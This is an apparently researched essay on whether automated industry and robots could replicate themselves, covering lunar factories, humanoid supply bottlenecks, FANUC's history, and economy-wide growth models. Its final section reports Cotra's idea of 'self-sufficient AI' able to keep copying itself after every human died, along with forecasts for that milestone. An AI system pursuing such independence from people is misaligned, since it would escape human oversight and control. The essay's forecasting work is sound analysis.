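He estimates that a 20-ton factory module would need 2 MW of electricity, which a solar array 100 metres square could supply in full sunlight. Running the module through one night would require about 700 MWh of storage. Lithium-ion batteries with that capacity, at 0.2 kWh per kilogram, would weigh 3,500 tons, 175 times as much as the factory.

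Ellery proposes the Magnox reactor, a British design from the 1950s that runs on natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant. Graphite blocks slow the neutrons, carbon dioxide carries away the heat, and a magnesium alloy encloses the fuel. The temperature stays below 450°C, so the reactor can use fairly simple metals.

He traces most of the reactor's materials to lunar rock or to metal from asteroids that have struck the Moon. Steel would need chromium, which takes an extra chain of chemical processes. He leaves out the beryllium, manganese and molybdenum, and would bury the reactor instead of building a concrete shell. More efficient reactors run hotter and need rarer alloys, so he considers them unattractive for a self-replicating system.

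Because uranium is scarce on the Moon, Ellery would use the reactor to turn thorium, which is more common there, into uranium-233. A factory would use up little fuel, about 2.6 kg of thorium a year for 2 MW by his figures. In the richest large area, where the soil contains about 10 parts per million of thorium, 260 tons of soil would supply a year's fuel if the plant recovered all the thorium.

Starting the reactor is much harder, because thorium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, used natural uranium and graphite, like a Magnox. It needed roughly 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide and more than 300 tons of graphite just to sustain a chain reaction. On the Moon, getting enough carbon for 300 tons of graphite would mean processing 3 million tons of soil, at Ellery's figure of 100 parts per million, unless the carbon came from carbon-rich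 asteroids. Getting the uranium would mean processing about 20 million tons of soil, even at the highest concentration he gives for the lunar surface.

It is therefore implausible that every 20-ton module could have its own Magnox reactor, although dozens of modules could share one. A reactor that started with concentrated uranium-233 could be much smaller, but another reactor would have to make that fuel first, or a rocket would have to bring it from Earth.

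## Could robots make all the parts of robots?

Building the power systems in the previous section would take many robots, which a closed industry would also have to make. Automatic machines already do most of the work of shaping a robot's parts, and robots assemble some of them. But no known robot factory makes its own chips, and the new humanoid factories rely heavily on components from other companies.

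### What a humanoid consists of

A humanoid robot has over 1,000 parts, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026). That figure is for parts stocked for an assembly line, so a ready-made motor or camera probably counts as one part.

Most of a robot's machinery is in its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a set of gears called a reducer slows the rotation and increases the force. Bearings let the joint turn smoothly, and an encoder measures its angle. Engineers call the whole unit an actuator. Some actuators, often in the legs, also contain a screw that converts rotation into a push or a pull.

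| Part | How factories make it | Already automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Presses stamp thin steel sheets for the core, and winding machines add copper coils | Mostly |
| Reducers | Machine tools cut and grind steel gears | Cutting and grinding mostly, fitting less so |
| Screws | Grinders finish a precise thread on a hardened steel rod | Mostly, but grinding is slow |
| Bearings | Machines forge, harden and grind rings and balls | Almost entirely |
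| Sensors | Chip plants make cameras and motion sensors; technicians often bond and calibrate torque sensors | Partly |
| Battery | Machines coat metal foil, roll or stack it into cells and add electrolyte | Cells almost entirely, packs partly |
| Computer | Chip plants make the chips, and machines place them on circuit boards | Mostly |
| Frame | Machines cast, mould or cut metal and plastic | Mostly |
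| Wiring and covers | Workers route cables and sew fabric | Least of all |

Even on the most automated of these lines, people still maintain the machines.

People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026) reports that a humanoid typically has 40 to 50 motors. Their cores need electrical steel, which is easy to magnetise, and a Chinese steelmaker ran more than 600 trials of different formulas in a year to develop a 0.2 mm sheet for them. The company estimates that 10,000 robots need about 100 tons, or 10 kg each. China made 19.63 million tons of electrical steel of all kinds in 2025, enough by weight for almost 2 billion robots, so developing the right formula was harder than producing enough steel.

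Frames have become much faster to make. The American robot company Figure says in *BotQ*, a description of its factory, that some parts of its prototype spent over a week on a computer-controlled cutting machine. Figure redesigned the robot for casting, moulding and stamping, and such parts now take less than 20 seconds. But this requires complex steel moulds, so a closed industry would also need a workshop to make them.

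Work on soft parts is less automated. In Shanghai, a worker sews the protective suits that cushion humanoids when they fall. At the robot maker 1X's California factory, automatic equipment winds the motor coils, but workers fit the covers and soft suit, according to Humanoid.guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise*.

### The ceiling set by reducers

If demand for robots suddenly jumped, production would depend on which component ran out first. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated this for the research group Epoch AI. They divided the world's yearly output of each component by the number that one robot needs. Reducers gave the lowest answer:

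| Type of reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists, fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Strain wave reducers show why these parts need such accurate machining. A thin, flexible gear bends into an oval inside a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. If the gear has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, the motor must turn 100 times to turn the joint once.

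By the same method, torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws to 1.5 million and servo motors to about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that they would not limit production for a long time.

The practical limit is below 500,000, because the calculation assumes that nobody else buys reducers. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. If each had six joints and one reducer per joint, the arms used about 3.4 million reducers. Denain and Rivière also based their parts list on a fairly simple humanoid. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the limit to about 170,000.

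Production in 2025 was far below either figure. Denain and Rivière estimate about 16,000 humanoids, with output doubling every six months. The German research institute MERICS reports that China made 12,800, about 90% of the world total, which implies about 14,000 worldwide. Bank of America estimates about 20,000, according to the Observer's *Humanoid robots aren’t ready to take jobs yet* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation.

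These totals depend on which robots count as humanoids. The Chinese company UBTECH alone sold 16,123 in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Small robots don't need the same heavy-duty reducers, so a count that includes them can grow quickly without straining the reducer supply.

A Chinese official said in July 2026 that the country expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids that year. If output reached 100,000 and kept doubling every six months, it would reach 500,000 a year about 14 months later. The limit set by reducer supply should be higher by then. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

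New factories also take time. Denain and Rivière estimate that building one takes at least 6–9 months in China, where 10–12 months is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In the United States, converting an existing car plant can take 6–10 months. Lingyi iTech, a components supplier, reports that its robot plant in Beijing took four months from planning to production, so the building probably already existed. The company aims to make 500,000 robots of various kinds a year by 2030.

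To make 10 million humanoids a year, the world would need about 10 million square metres of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take around 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. UBTECH's new factory in Liuzhou, which has 14,000 square metres for 10,000 robots a year, suggests that the floor space is about right, since a thousand such factories would cover 14 million square metres.

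Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, and assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Their ceilings cover components but not the machines that make them.

### Why chips and magnets are different

A shortage of reducers is a problem of quantity, because an industry that can make 3 million can make 6 million by adding gear-cutting and grinding machines. Those machines consist mostly of castings, motors, gears, screws and bearings, the same kinds of part that a robot factory already needs. Their control chips can be old designs. Reducers need accuracy of a few thousandths of a millimetre, not a few millionths, and their makers don't need clean rooms.

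Making chips requires lithography machines and a supply of ultrapure materials, and making the strongest magnets requires a rare-earth refinery. An industry that lacks these cannot make up for them by adding more of the machines it already has, such as gear grinders.

Epoch's ceilings are therefore a poor guide to closure. The world makes 7 billion cameras a year, so cameras hardly limit robot production, but each one has an image sensor, which is a chip. An isolated industry with a good machine shop could probably learn to make reducers long before it could make cameras.

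### From FANUC to UBTECH

In September 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a factory in which robots would make other robots almost without human help. The $38 million plant opened in January 1981. FANUC expected it to make $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million worth five years later with 200. According to Freitas and Merkle, the plant ran one or two shifts out of three with nobody present, but was unprofitable and eventually closed.

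People probably did much of the assembly at first. Hartley (1983), in *Fanuc switches to robot assembly*, describes a new factory where many robots assembled motors, and the word "switches" suggests that robot assembly was new to Fanuc. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983), a short report, also describes robots that handled parts at machine tools and assembled them into servo motors. The claim that robots made robots almost unaided therefore fits machining better than assembly.

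FANUC's robot factory restarted in April 1998. A two-armed robot with a camera system and six force sensors assembled smaller robots, and another part of the factory assembled larger ones automatically. Freitas and Merkle call these robots "effectively, self-replicating", but add the condition "given parts".

FANUC now makes many of those parts too. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes robots that cast, press, machine and paint parts, and a fully automatic line that assembles and tests servo amplifiers, the electronics that drive the motors. The machining factories can run unattended at night and at weekends. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, robots have cut, bent, welded and painted the cabinets for robot controllers since 2000. In 2024 FANUC moved its machining into one new factory, where even changing the jaws that grip parts in a lathe is automatic.

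Some of FANUC's production machines also make parts for machines like themselves. Its Robodrill machine tools cut parts in a factory that supplies components for new Robodrills and robots. Its Roboshot moulding machines make plastic parts for the controllers and motors that FANUC puts in its machines. FANUC has come closer to replication than Ford did at the River Rouge. But people still help assemble Robodrill spindles and the heavy parts of Roboshots. None of the 14 kinds of factory that FANUC describes makes chips, bearings, magnets or steel.

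The humanoid factories are newer and mostly less automated. At UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, which started production on 12 September 2026, humanoids unload, stack and carry goods alongside human staff. Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision opened a plant in Foshan in March 2026 that makes a robot every 30 minutes. CnTechPost's *Automated factory capable of building 1 robot every 30 minutes opens* (2026) calls the line automated, but People's Daily Online describes technicians assembling the robots together with automatic equipment and pushing them firmly to test their balance.

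The carmaker Xpeng says automatic machines do more than 80% of the "core processes" on its humanoid line (TechNode, 2026). That could still leave plenty of work for people, depending on which processes count as core. A photograph in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026) shows workers assembling robots at Lingyi iTech's Beijing plant when journalists visited in May 2026.

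Figure planned to have humanoids building humanoids at its BotQ factory in 2025. In spring 2026, it reported that it had produced more than 350 robots and could make one an hour. It listed their uses as research, data collection, housework and commercial development, but not work on its own production line. One robot an hour is at most 8,760 a year, short of the factory's advertised capacity of 12,000. Just over 80% of the robots pass their final tests on the first attempt.

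| Factory | What robots and other machines do | What people do | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, 1981 | Machine parts, unattended for some shifts | Supervise, and probably assemble | Not listed |
| FANUC, today | Cast, press, machine and paint parts; assemble motors and amplifiers | Help with spindles and heavy parts | Chips, steel and other materials |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | Unload, stack and carry; help with assembly | Work alongside the robots | Chips and other components |
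| Leju and Dongfang, Foshan | Deliver parts; help with assembly | Assemble, wire and test | Ready-made components |
| Xpeng | Over 80% of "core processes" | Not given | Not given |
| Figure, BotQ | Grease gearboxes, test battery cells | Probably most other assembly | Parts from hundreds of suppliers |
| 1X, Hayward | Wind motor coils | Fit covers, inspect; over 200 staff | Copper wire and other materials |

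If Xpeng automated all its assembly but still bought every component, its production line would not be closed. Like the Cornell cubes, it would assemble robots from parts made elsewhere.

According to MERICS, Texas Instruments has bought UBTECH humanoids for its chip plants, and UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. The robots could therefore help make chips for more robots, but they would still depend on the plants' other equipment, which neither company's robots can make.

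### Could the number of robots double every year?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates how fast robots and factories could multiply if AI could control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Davidson and Hadshar expect that, with today's physical technology, the number of robots would at first double in about a year. The most recent doubling took six years.

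Davidson and Hadshar reach this figure in two ways. One compares the value of factories with the value they add each year. In 2022 US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value, so it would take about two years to add as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. (The note gives these sums in billions instead of trillions and inverts the formula, but the result is correct.) They think AI management could make this two to four times faster. They ignore human labour costs because they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh those costs.

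Two years is strictly a payback time. As with solar farms, if new factories immediately helped to build more, the doubling time would be about 0.69 times as long, or 17 months. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that all manufacturing value could become machinery. Much of that value is food, medicine and other goods, often made in factories that cannot switch to making machines.

The other approach is to estimate how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a $100,000 construction cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate to 1–2 years because the robots would also need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive. They then shorten it to about a year or less because AI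 would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

The five-month payback time depends heavily on how well the robots work. UBTECH said in January 2026 that its latest humanoids were at most half as efficient as people. A robot that was half as productive per hour as a person and worked around the clock would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to pay for itself. If it cost $46,000, the average price of Leju's full-size humanoid in 2025, it would take nine months. Neither figure includes the cost of the new factories.

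Neither approach tests for closure. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a whole network of robots and factories could make everything, not that a single robot could copy itself, so their boundary is essentially the entire industrial economy. Calculations in money would also not reveal a vital part that the network could not make. The note is not entirely consistent about its conclusion, since one passage describes the initial doubling time as "a few years".

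Wartime production shows that output of a complicated product can double in less than a year. Denain and Rivière collected these growth rates, from which the doubling times follow:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
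| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

The drone figure looks too low. Denain and Rivière also write that production of these drones grew from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year, which would need much faster growth. The figure is close to their growth rate for drones of all kinds, so it may describe those instead.

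Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid output will be 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If demand surged then, they think 1.5–3 million a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030. Output would have to double every 9 to 12 months without any help from robots, which is about as fast as Davidson and Hadshar estimate. But this growth would draw on the rest of the economy, as it did when the United States converted car factories to make military vehicles. Those factories could make tanks quickly because other industries had already made their buildings and machine tools, which a closed system would have to make itself.

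Even if the number of humanoids doubled every year, it would take ten years to go from 100,000 to 100 million, and a little over thirteen to reach a billion. This agrees with a more cautious forecast in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where one participant expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that the cost of making a robot falls by 20% with every doubling of production, which would halve it after about three doublings. If the growth rate doubled each time the cost halved, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. At that pace, the world would have 100 million robots in about five and a half years.

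That pattern cannot continue for long, because it would produce an infinite number of robots within six years. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that one slowly improving kind of equipment could hold back everything else. For example, if robot factories doubled every year but chip plants doubled only every three years, after six years there would be 64 times as many robot factories but only four times as many chip plants to supply them.

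## How small could a closed industrial economy be, and how fast could it copy itself?

Together, the world's factories make the machinery they use. A robot plant can't make its own chips and a chip plant can't make its own lithography machines, but other factories do. Full closure is therefore possible for a large enough industrial system, at least with people doing part of the work. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman making this argument about factories in the United States. It works better for the whole world, because American factories contain a lot of imported machinery.

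Freitas and Zachary pointed out that the machines that make all other machines are only a subset of all machines. Nobody has yet worked out how small that subset could be, but the evidence on how fast it could grow is better.

### From 15 tons to a billion people

Estimates by mass come from space engineers. Between 1978 and 1980, the Space Studies Institute held workshops on the smallest industrial plant that could process lunar materials. According to Freitas and Merkle, the workshops produced estimates of 15–107 tons for several types of partially self-replicating lunar factory that could double in 90 days. Freitas separately proposed a 433-ton seed for a self-copying interstellar probe. NASA's team compared these figures when it chose 100 tons for its lunar factory. None of the estimates is based on a full parts list, so they are probably too low for a system without imports.

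Estimates by population instead concern how many people it takes to maintain today's technology. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed between 100 million and one billion. He based the upper figure on the rough combined population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). For the lower figure, he noted that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, as reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. Even a niche with 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year. Stross did not add up the specialities, and reaching 100 million people would take 200 sectors the size of civil aviation.

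In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …*, the economist Quiggin (2025) reaches a figure of about 600 million people. He starts with a US population of 400 million, then adds 100 million people abroad who produce goods and services for the United States and another 100 million who supply those people. (The US population is about 340 million, which would give a total of 540 million.) His method is weak because it counts only a share of each foreign industry. If American customers buy a tenth of a Dutch company's machines, it counts a tenth of the company's staff, but a tenth of the company could not make the machines.

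These two kinds of estimate are far apart. Rich countries have roughly 10 tons of steel in use per person, so an economy of 100 million people would contain about a billion tons. Even if only a tenth of that were industrial equipment, that equipment would weigh a million times as much as NASA's seed.

Smaller figures for space settlements don't show that a closed industrial economy could be that small. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), for example, assumes deliveries from Earth and leaves the local economy for future work.

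An automated industry could be smaller than Stross's or Quiggin's because it would not need airlines, schools or restaurants. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay proposing a small automated workshop, describes the entire economy as the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself. That can't be literally true, since an economy without pianos, piano makers and piano teachers would work just as well, as the discussion below the essay points out.

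### Two industries that supply each other

An input-output table helps identify the pianos. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that his projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

Here is an invented economy with only two industries:

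| Needed per $100 of yearly output | Steel mill | Machine works |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | $20 | $40 |
| Machines in place | $200 | $100 |

Suppose the machine works produces $100 million of machines a year and uses $40 million of steel. The steel mill has to make $50 million of steel, because it uses $10 million itself. Together, the two industries need $200 million of machines in place. If a tenth of those wear out each year, $20 million of the new machines are replacements, and the other $80 million are available for expansion. The economy can therefore grow at 40% a year, doubling in about 21 months if new machines start work immediately.

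This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. For any number of industries, the balance is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the inputs it uses up, D the equipment it has to replace, and B the equipment it needs in place. A computer finds the mix of industries with the highest g. In that mix, every industry grows at the same rate.

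Hair salons added to the example would buy scissors and chairs, but neither the mill nor the machine works would buy haircuts. The fastest-growing mix therefore has no salons. The same applies to most goods and services that only households buy.

Company purchases are harder to sort. If a mining company buys lunch for its miners, the table records lunch as an input to ore. A robot mine would not need lunch, but someone has to go through the table and decide which purchases to exclude.

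### An American economy run by robots

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 2017 US tables covering 398 industries. Binder replaces every worker with machines and leaves production methods otherwise unchanged. In the model, a $30,000 robot works around the clock and does the physical work of about four people. The AI runs on data-centre servers, each of which costs $425,000 (including its share of the building) and does the mental work of about 130 people.

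The fastest-growing mix looks very different from today's economy:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries rise from about 10% of output to 62%. Robots and data centres take only a small share, so their cost has little effect on growth. If factories run around the clock, as in wartime, the growth rate is 0.85 a year with free labour. With robots and computers at these prices it is 0.79, which means doubling in ten and a half months. If the robots cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing, the rate would still be 0.46.

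Binder then makes the estimate more realistic in steps:

| Included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last step depends on what people want, which we cannot predict from a table of production methods. A commentator who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder similarly argued that the whole analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

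### Poorer ore and slower building

Faster growth uses up the best ore sooner. Copper miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and dig about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times larger, the poorest ore in use would contain about 0.15% copper, and each ton of copper would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are mostly scattered through ordinary minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

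Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that even this has little effect at first. Binder estimates the loss at about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings.

Oil is a bigger problem. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, and Binder estimates that doubling the economy would use 700–1,000 billion. At that rate, oil would run out when the economy reached about two and a half to three times its present size. At the growth rates in the table, that would happen within two years.

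The economy would then need another source of energy. Binder calculates growth rates of 0.45 a year for a grid of solar panels with four hours of batteries and 0.50 for a nuclear grid, at projected 2030 costs. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, although Binder presents that figure as covering the switch to renewable power. With the same construction delays, the rates fall to about 0.40 and 0.44, giving doubling times of 19–21 months. Binder has also agreed that four hours of batteries would not be enough. For an economy with current methods and no oil, a doubling time of nearly two years is therefore a better estimate than 14 months.

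Delays slow growth here as they did for solar power, because a half-built factory produces nothing. Builders add materials throughout construction, so a factory that takes a year to build ties up its materials for about six months on average. Binder assumes average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. If structures took four years to build, and so had an average delay of two years, the growth rate would drop from 0.79 to about 0.48 per year, and the economy would still double in less than a year and a half.

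### Today's economy as the starting point

The United States could not start growing this fast immediately, because it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the fastest way to shift from today's mix of production to the fastest-growing one without reducing consumption. During this shift, energy production takes about four years to double, and about two more to double again.

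He also considers a smaller start, in which investors put a fixed share of the country's output into a separate automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. This industry would match the existing economy in about five years if they put in 13% of output, or in twelve years if they put in 0.1%, about $30 billion a year.

If these figures are right, starting 130 times smaller causes a delay of only about seven years. But $30 billion is less than the $40 billion that Terafab may spend on lithography machines alone. An industry that started at this size would have to buy its chipmaking equipment for years, however fast it grew.

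The third part of the series allows production methods to change. Robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments, and buildings could be cheaper and less durable, as Binder's solar panels are. A robot economy could also return to old methods. In 1947 American steel mills used more workers and less machinery per ton than they do now, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. By Binder's calculation, the US economy's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947.

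He therefore also combines production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, using a computer to choose the best year's method for each of 97 comparable products. Robots and computers still have to be made with 2017 methods. Overall, he estimates a growth rate of 1–2 per year, or doubling every four to eight months.

The case for removing offices is strong, and removing them raises growth to 0.88 a year by itself, with delays included. The upper half of the range is much less certain, partly because Claude's estimates of how far designers could cut down each type of equipment aren't based on measurements.

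### What the table does with a Dutch lithography machine

When an American chip plant buys a lithography machine from ASML, the US data record a purchase of machinery, without separating imports from domestic goods. Binder assumes an economy without foreign trade, so in his calculation American machine builders supply all such machinery, using the same inputs as for the machines they already make.

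The result is a growth rate for an economy that *could* make all its imports in this way. It doesn't show that the United States can, since the table would look just as complete if every lithography machine in the country came from the Netherlands. Binder's results for other countries have the same limitation. Excluding two countries with unreliable data, the growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, assuming free labour and current working hours. A table for the whole world would avoid the problem, since the world has no imports, but the international tables he uses have only 45 industries.

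Averaging over broad categories can also understate how long growth takes. Suppose 95% of chipmaking equipment, by value, comes from factories that can double their capacity in one year, and the other 5% is lithography machines, whose makers need five years. The average doubling time is 1.2 years, but a new chip plant needs both kinds of equipment, so it would have to wait five years unless the lithography makers had started expanding earlier.

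The American data on equipment are especially coarse. They cover about 70 groups of industries and 60 types of equipment and buildings, so Binder has to assume that each of his 398 industries needs as much equipment per dollar of output as the average for its group.

Binder argues that more detail would raise the growth rate. The US rate is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. A more detailed table lets the economy drop slow industries it does not need, but the rate would fall if the table revealed a slow industry that the economy needs. Going from 398 industries to several thousand could therefore raise or lower the rate.

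### Would chips hold everything back?

Readers of the series raised this problem for chips. One suspected that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be the main obstacle, though perhaps only after several doublings, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to deliver. More money might not solve that. Another suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand.

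Binder, replying as djbinder, argued that chipmaking accounts for too little of the economy's equipment to slow it much, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delivery times. But he conceded that he had not studied this in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector. The third part of the series assigns chip plants their own delays, but its equipment data are no more detailed than before.

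A simple calculation supports Binder's argument about delivery times. Suppose the economy doubles every year and a chip plant takes three years to build. A plant started today will serve an economy eight times as large when it opens, so there must be seven plants under construction for every one in operation. At worst, this makes chip plants eight times as expensive, because the same resources could have grown eightfold in those three years. If chip plants were 1% of all equipment, they would take up about 8% of the economy's investment, which would slow growth only slightly.

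But this applies to an economy that planned for the delay years in advance. A speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion of supply chains says that a shortage of cheap chips can stop production of every product that contains them in the short run, but that in the long run companies can redesign their products, and the damage is closer to the cost of the chips. Rapid growth from today's economy would begin in the short run, with 48 new EUV machines a year.

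The calculation also assumes that the industry knows how to build another chip plant and another mirror workshop. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip production over the next decade, although they consider a large expansion plausible. Binder assumes that AI has already removed that limit. If he is right, chips would probably delay rapid growth rather than prevent it.

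### Why small economies need simpler products

Binder's method cannot give a minimum size because it does not account for equipment, such as a rolling mill, that comes only in whole units. If every industry in the two-industry example were a thousandth as large, the calculated growth rate would still be 40%.

Suppose a closed economy needs 5,000 tons of general equipment, such as furnaces and lathes, which can make its own mass in machinery each year. It also needs 9,000 kinds of specialised machine, from bearing grinders to mirror polishers. One of each, at an average of 5 tons, adds 45,000 tons. Most of these machines are idle nearly all the time, because such a small economy rarely needs the things they make, such as a new mirror.

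Building a separate copy of this economy would take ten years, since the general equipment has to make 50,000 tons of machinery. But doubling its output might take only one year, because the economy would need just another 5,000 tons of general equipment, while the specialised machines could run for more hours. Idle capacity therefore makes the seed much heavier and slows copying, but it does not slow early growth.

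Designers can make the seed lighter by replacing specialised machines with slower general-purpose ones. A lathe that takes a day to make a part is fast enough if the economy needs ten such parts a year. Designers can also choose simpler products or leave some out. One participant in the discussion of the self-reproducing workshop thought designers should not take this too far, and should aim for something much larger than a one-metre cube.

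Advanced chips are the hardest product to fit into a small economy. A standard EUV machine weighs about 180 tons, more than NASA's entire seed. At Terafab's planned pace, it would expose enough wafers for about 70 million 1 cm² chips a year. An industry that needed only a few thousand would still need a whole machine. An economy that made only older chips could be much smaller, but it could not make its own processors for modern AI.

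Small economies are also likely to lack things they seldom use. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* recommends that a test of a settlement's independence count calibration standards, software checks and expert advice from Earth as outside support if the settlement needs them.

Another way to save mass is to make the machines smaller. A commenter on Binder's series argued that most industrial processes run five times faster in equipment one-fifth the length, width and height, because parts and tools travel a shorter distance. Such equipment would weigh 1/125 as much. By his rough estimate, an economy of this kind could double in about five weeks and later build full-sized machines. He noted that ovens and electric motors do not scale this way. Lithography would not either, because the wavelength of the light and the precision the mirrors need stay the same.

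## How much of the chain still needs human workers?

Binder's growth rates are based on the assumption that robots and AI do all the work, but no large industry operates that way today. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing people from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. Combine harvesters have replaced most farm workers, but they would sit unused without the few who remain.

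### Are people part of the system?

If workers count as part of the system, it has to feed, house and train them, and replace those who retire. The world economy does all this, so by that standard it is closed. If workers come from outside, their labour is an outside input, much like a vitamin part. But labour has no mass, so a factory could make 100% of its parts by mass and still be unable to run without workers.

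Friedman argued that existing factories prove closure is possible, since they made one another. Critics object that those factories depend on people, who have to reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that if medicine could stop ageing, a group of people who never had children could run the economy indefinitely. They also argue that an economy that produces all its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

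The second reply is right about parts, because if the world's factories can make every machine they contain, it must be possible to manufacture them all. But it treats people only as controllers, and many also work with their hands. Workers' ability to lay cables and fit covers on robots does not show that machines could do those jobs. Under the first reply, the economy would not need children but would still need workers, and the reply suits only an economy that grows slowly. If the amount of machinery doubled every year while the workforce stayed the same size, each worker would have to look after about 1,000 times as much after ten years.

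Freitas and Merkle also quote Evan Malone, who asks whether a factory in which an AI directs human workers is more or less self-replicating than one in which people direct robots. The first needs people for manual work and the second needs them for control, so either would stop if the people left.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. The population includes its chips, robots and power plants, and the industry that makes them. At first the population might fit more copies onto the same chips by improving its software, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build power plants.

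The test depends on which machines are in place as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them all, the AI might not take over the plants quickly enough to survive. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage of the definition, because she expects companies to automate their plants soon after AI can run them.

In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in Asterisk, gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

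Cotra has since described three milestones that any sector could pass. At "adequacy", machines can just barely produce something without people. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Self-sufficient AI roughly corresponds to adequacy for the whole chain that produces AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives mid-2032 as Cotra's median date for parity in that chain. The post's own estimate for a similar milestone, which also covers winning wars, is late 2034. A sector cannot reach parity unless it can produce something without people, so Cotra's median for self-sufficiency should be mid-2032 or earlier.

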